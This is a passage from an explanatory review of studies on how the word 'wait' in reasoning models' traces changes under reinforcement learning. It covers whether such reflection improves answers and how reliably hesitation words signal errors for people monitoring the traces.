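Kou and colleagues compare this with grammaticalization, the process by which an ordinary expression becomes a grammatical marker, as "going to" became a way of talking about the future. Expressions often become shorter in this process, but Kou and colleagues had predicted that "Wait," with its comma, would become the fixed form. The opposite happened, though in Olmo 3 Think reinforcement learning raised the share of "Wait," from 55.0% to 78.2%. These changes therefore depend on the model and the training recipe, and Kou and colleagues do not claim that reinforcement learning is a form of grammaticalization.

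The change of form also affects word counts. In the zero-RL run, the rate of "wait" in any spelling rose from 4.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 tokens, while the rate of the exact form "Wait," rose only from about 4.4 to 4.7. Counting only the exact form would miss almost all of the increase.

A few published examples suggest that the word came to be used more broadly. On one problem, the base model writes "Wait, is that correct?" and "Wait, that can't be right." The final model writes "Wait, but hold on." and "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", the second of which restates a value that was already correct. Kou and colleagues chose the problem and the sentences by fixed rules, so cherry-picking is unlikely, but the examples all come from a single problem.

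A broader measure gave a similar result. Kou and colleagues grouped instances of the word by their surrounding text and compared the proportions of these groups in the base and final models. The difference was 0.05, compared with 0.002 from chance variation within the base model. In Olmo 3 Think, the difference was about what chance would produce.

### Why the insertion experiment was inconclusive

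The injected-error test shows what comes before a "wait", so Kou and colleagues inserted the word themselves to find out what it causes. They chose 300 points in solutions where the last step was correct and the model had carried on. At each point they added "Wait,", another word or nothing, and had the model write four continuations. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which could not see the inserted word, then judged whether the next three sentences revised the correct step.

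| Inserted text | Base model | Final zero-RL model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8% | 6.7% |
| "Next," | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| "Hmm," | 8.8% | 13.2% |
| "Hold on," | 13.3% | 21.3% |
| "Wait," | 11.7% | 20.8% |

Taken at face value, these figures support the operator account. "Wait," led to more revisions of correct steps than the neutral "Next,", and the gap grew from 6.7 to 15.3 points during training. "Hold on," had about the same effect as "Wait,", so the effect would belong to a family of expressions rather than one word.

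However, the judge was not reliable enough. On 40 of the continuations, it found only 26.8% of the revisions that human annotators identified. The same model also got the trend in revisions backwards in the sentence audit.

Kou and colleagues had also planned a measure that needed no judge, in which software checked whether the continuation gave a different value for the quantity in the last step. Continuations after "Wait," changed the value no more often than those after "Next," with a difference of −1.2 points and a 95% interval from −4.5 to 2.0. But when another language model reviewed 50 of the changes that the software had flagged, it confirmed only five. Because the judge-based measure missed most revisions and the software mostly flagged things that were not changes, the results can't be used to choose between the operator account and its rivals.

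If the judge's labels are roughly right, reinforcement learning did not create the effect, because the word already prompted revisions in the Olmo 3 base model. In Qwen2.5-32B, a base model that almost never writes "wait" on its own, the gap between "Wait," and "Next," was 36.2 points. This would fit Essential AI's finding that partly trained models treat an added "Wait," as a cue that something is wrong. Better labels for the existing continuations might settle the question without new training.

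### Whether reflection improves the answer

When "wait" follows a real mistake, it helps only if the model then corrects the mistake. Liu and colleagues tested whether reflection helps in the finished R1-Zero, which reflects more often than its base model. They chose MATH questions on which it had reflected in at least one of eight attempts and sampled 100 responses to each. On nearly half of the questions, responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without it.

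R1-Zero's responses with reflection were more accurate than those without it on slightly more than half of the questions. The remaining questions, where reflection brought no gain, are weaker evidence against it than they may seem, because they include any question that R1-Zero answers correctly every time, with or without reflection. Liu and colleagues also limit their conclusion to the finished model, because reflection may have helped it explore different solutions during training.

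In one training run in *Rethinking RL Scaling for Vision Language Models*, the share of responses with reflection words rose, but the accuracy of those responses stayed between 20% and 30%.

*First Try Matters* tracks how the answer develops in solutions from eight reasoning models with between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters, some trained by reinforcement learning and some by distillation. Each model wrote 3,427 solutions to problems from five mathematics benchmarks. Another language model marked every line where a solution reached a possible answer, and the study counts the text between each possible answer and the next as reflection.

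More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged. In most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. Models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, which is evidence against the idea that they reflect mainly when they are struggling.

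This definition leaves out everything before the first answer. If a model writes "wait" halfway through a derivation, then finds and fixes a wrong sign, it has reflected successfully, but the study counts only the corrected first answer. The small gains therefore apply to rechecking a finished answer, not to every use of "wait".

The same study also tested whether such reflections are useful as training data. The researchers took correct traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B that reached the right answer more than six times. They cut these traces after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, to make six training sets with increasing amounts of reflection. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the set with the longest traces covered 3,405 problems, compared with 6,754 for the set with the shortest. They then fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on each set.

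Models trained on the longest traces from Qwen3-8B scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this, and corrections after the first answer for only 0.3. The researchers suggest that traces with more reflection show the model several ways through the same problem. If so, text full of "wait" can make a model better at mathematics even when the rechecking seldom corrects anything. The experiment used fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning works the same way.

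Reflection can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Qwen Pilot calls this an "Oops Moment" and describes two cases from its zero-RL run. In one, the model reaches 3507, writes "Wait, let me double check...", adds a condition that is not in the problem, and answers 15. In the other, it reaches 11, writes "However, re-examining the problem...", and answers 17. Two cases do not show how common this is. In the eight models covered by *First Try Matters*, accuracy rose after the first answer, so more solutions must have changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

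### Changes of strategy during GRPO

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, followed changes of strategy during training instead of words. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO for up to 1,000 steps on three kinds of task: cryptic crossword clues, mathematics, and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free one car. They tested 20 checkpoints per task at four temperatures, for a total of 723,200 traces. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on mathematics.

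GPT-4o classified each trace by whether it contained a shift, where the reasoning model abandoned one strategy for another. A trace qualified only if it had an explicit cue, such as "wait" or "actually". On MATH-500, GPT-4o's labels agreed well with the majority vote of human annotators (kappa = 0.79).

Only 6.31% of traces contained a shift, and shifts did not become more frequent as training went on. In the smallest model, traces with a shift were correct 2.57% of the time, compared with 16.44% for traces without one.

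That contrast exaggerates the harm, because it mixes tasks of very different difficulty. About 83% of the small model's shifts came from Rush Hour, which it almost never solved with or without one. The results for each task look quite different:

| Task, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossword clues | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
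| Rush Hour | 14.3% | About 0% | About 0% |

In mathematics, the gap narrows from 18 points to about 8 when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compare solutions to the same problem, so more than half of it comes from the model changing strategy more often on hard problems. The remaining 8 points don't necessarily mean that shifts do harm, since a model may change strategy because its solution is already failing. For crossword clues, the same adjustment makes the advantage of traces with a shift statistically indistinguishable from zero.

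The finding that shifts did not increase also comes from short runs in which the models learned little. Training raised the small model's accuracy in mathematics only from 31% to 35%, and the larger Qwen model's from 61.6% to 66.4%. R1-Zero trained for ten times as many steps, and its use of "wait" did not spike until after step 8,000. The study is good evidence that GRPO doesn't automatically produce more shifts in strategy, but it is poor evidence about long, successful runs.

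To test whether reconsidering could help, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had the model answer every question again with an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right answers to wrong ones. Repeating the experiment with a neutral cue would show how much of the gain comes from the wording rather than from a second attempt. Even so, asking the model to reconsider seems to help where its own changes of strategy do not.

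### Reading "wait" as a sign of doubt

Some methods estimate a model's uncertainty from the hesitation words in its traces, and people who monitor reasoning models read the same text for signs of trouble. The Olmo 3 figures show how much such a reading depends on the checkpoint. Suppose that 10% of steps contain an error and that the rates from the injected-error test apply:

| Chance that the step contains an error | Base model | Final zero-RL model |
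|---|---|---|
| "Wait" follows | 21% | 24% |
| "Wait" does not follow | 7% | 4% |

In both models, steps followed by "wait" are more likely to contain an error than other steps, but more than three quarters of them are still correct. Steps not followed by "wait" are more likely to be correct in the final model than in the base model.

Over a whole trace, the final model writes "wait" about 2.5 times as often as the base model, yet it solves far more problems. Anyone who treated this count as a measure of doubt would conclude that the more accurate model was less certain. A warning threshold of 8 instances per 1,000 tokens would be well above the base model's average and well below the final model's.

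The absence of "wait" can also be unrelated to whether an answer is correct. Kou and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to use the word, and reinforcement learning then removed it. The trained model still got more than a fifth of the problems wrong, and none of those wrong responses contained "wait".

How much weight a "wait" deserves therefore has to be determined by measurements on the checkpoint in question, with the prompt and temperature that people will use. Kou and colleagues planned to compare monitors based on the word's literal meaning with one adjusted to each checkpoint, but did not run the comparison. They tested blocking "wait" on four models, after steps where the model was nearly certain of its next tokens, and it did not meet the criteria they had set in advance.

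The injected-error test needs only a model's output, so anyone who can run a checkpoint can repeat it. The injected errors should resemble the ones the monitor is meant to catch, because a model may write "wait" after a wrong sum but not after a wrong assumption.
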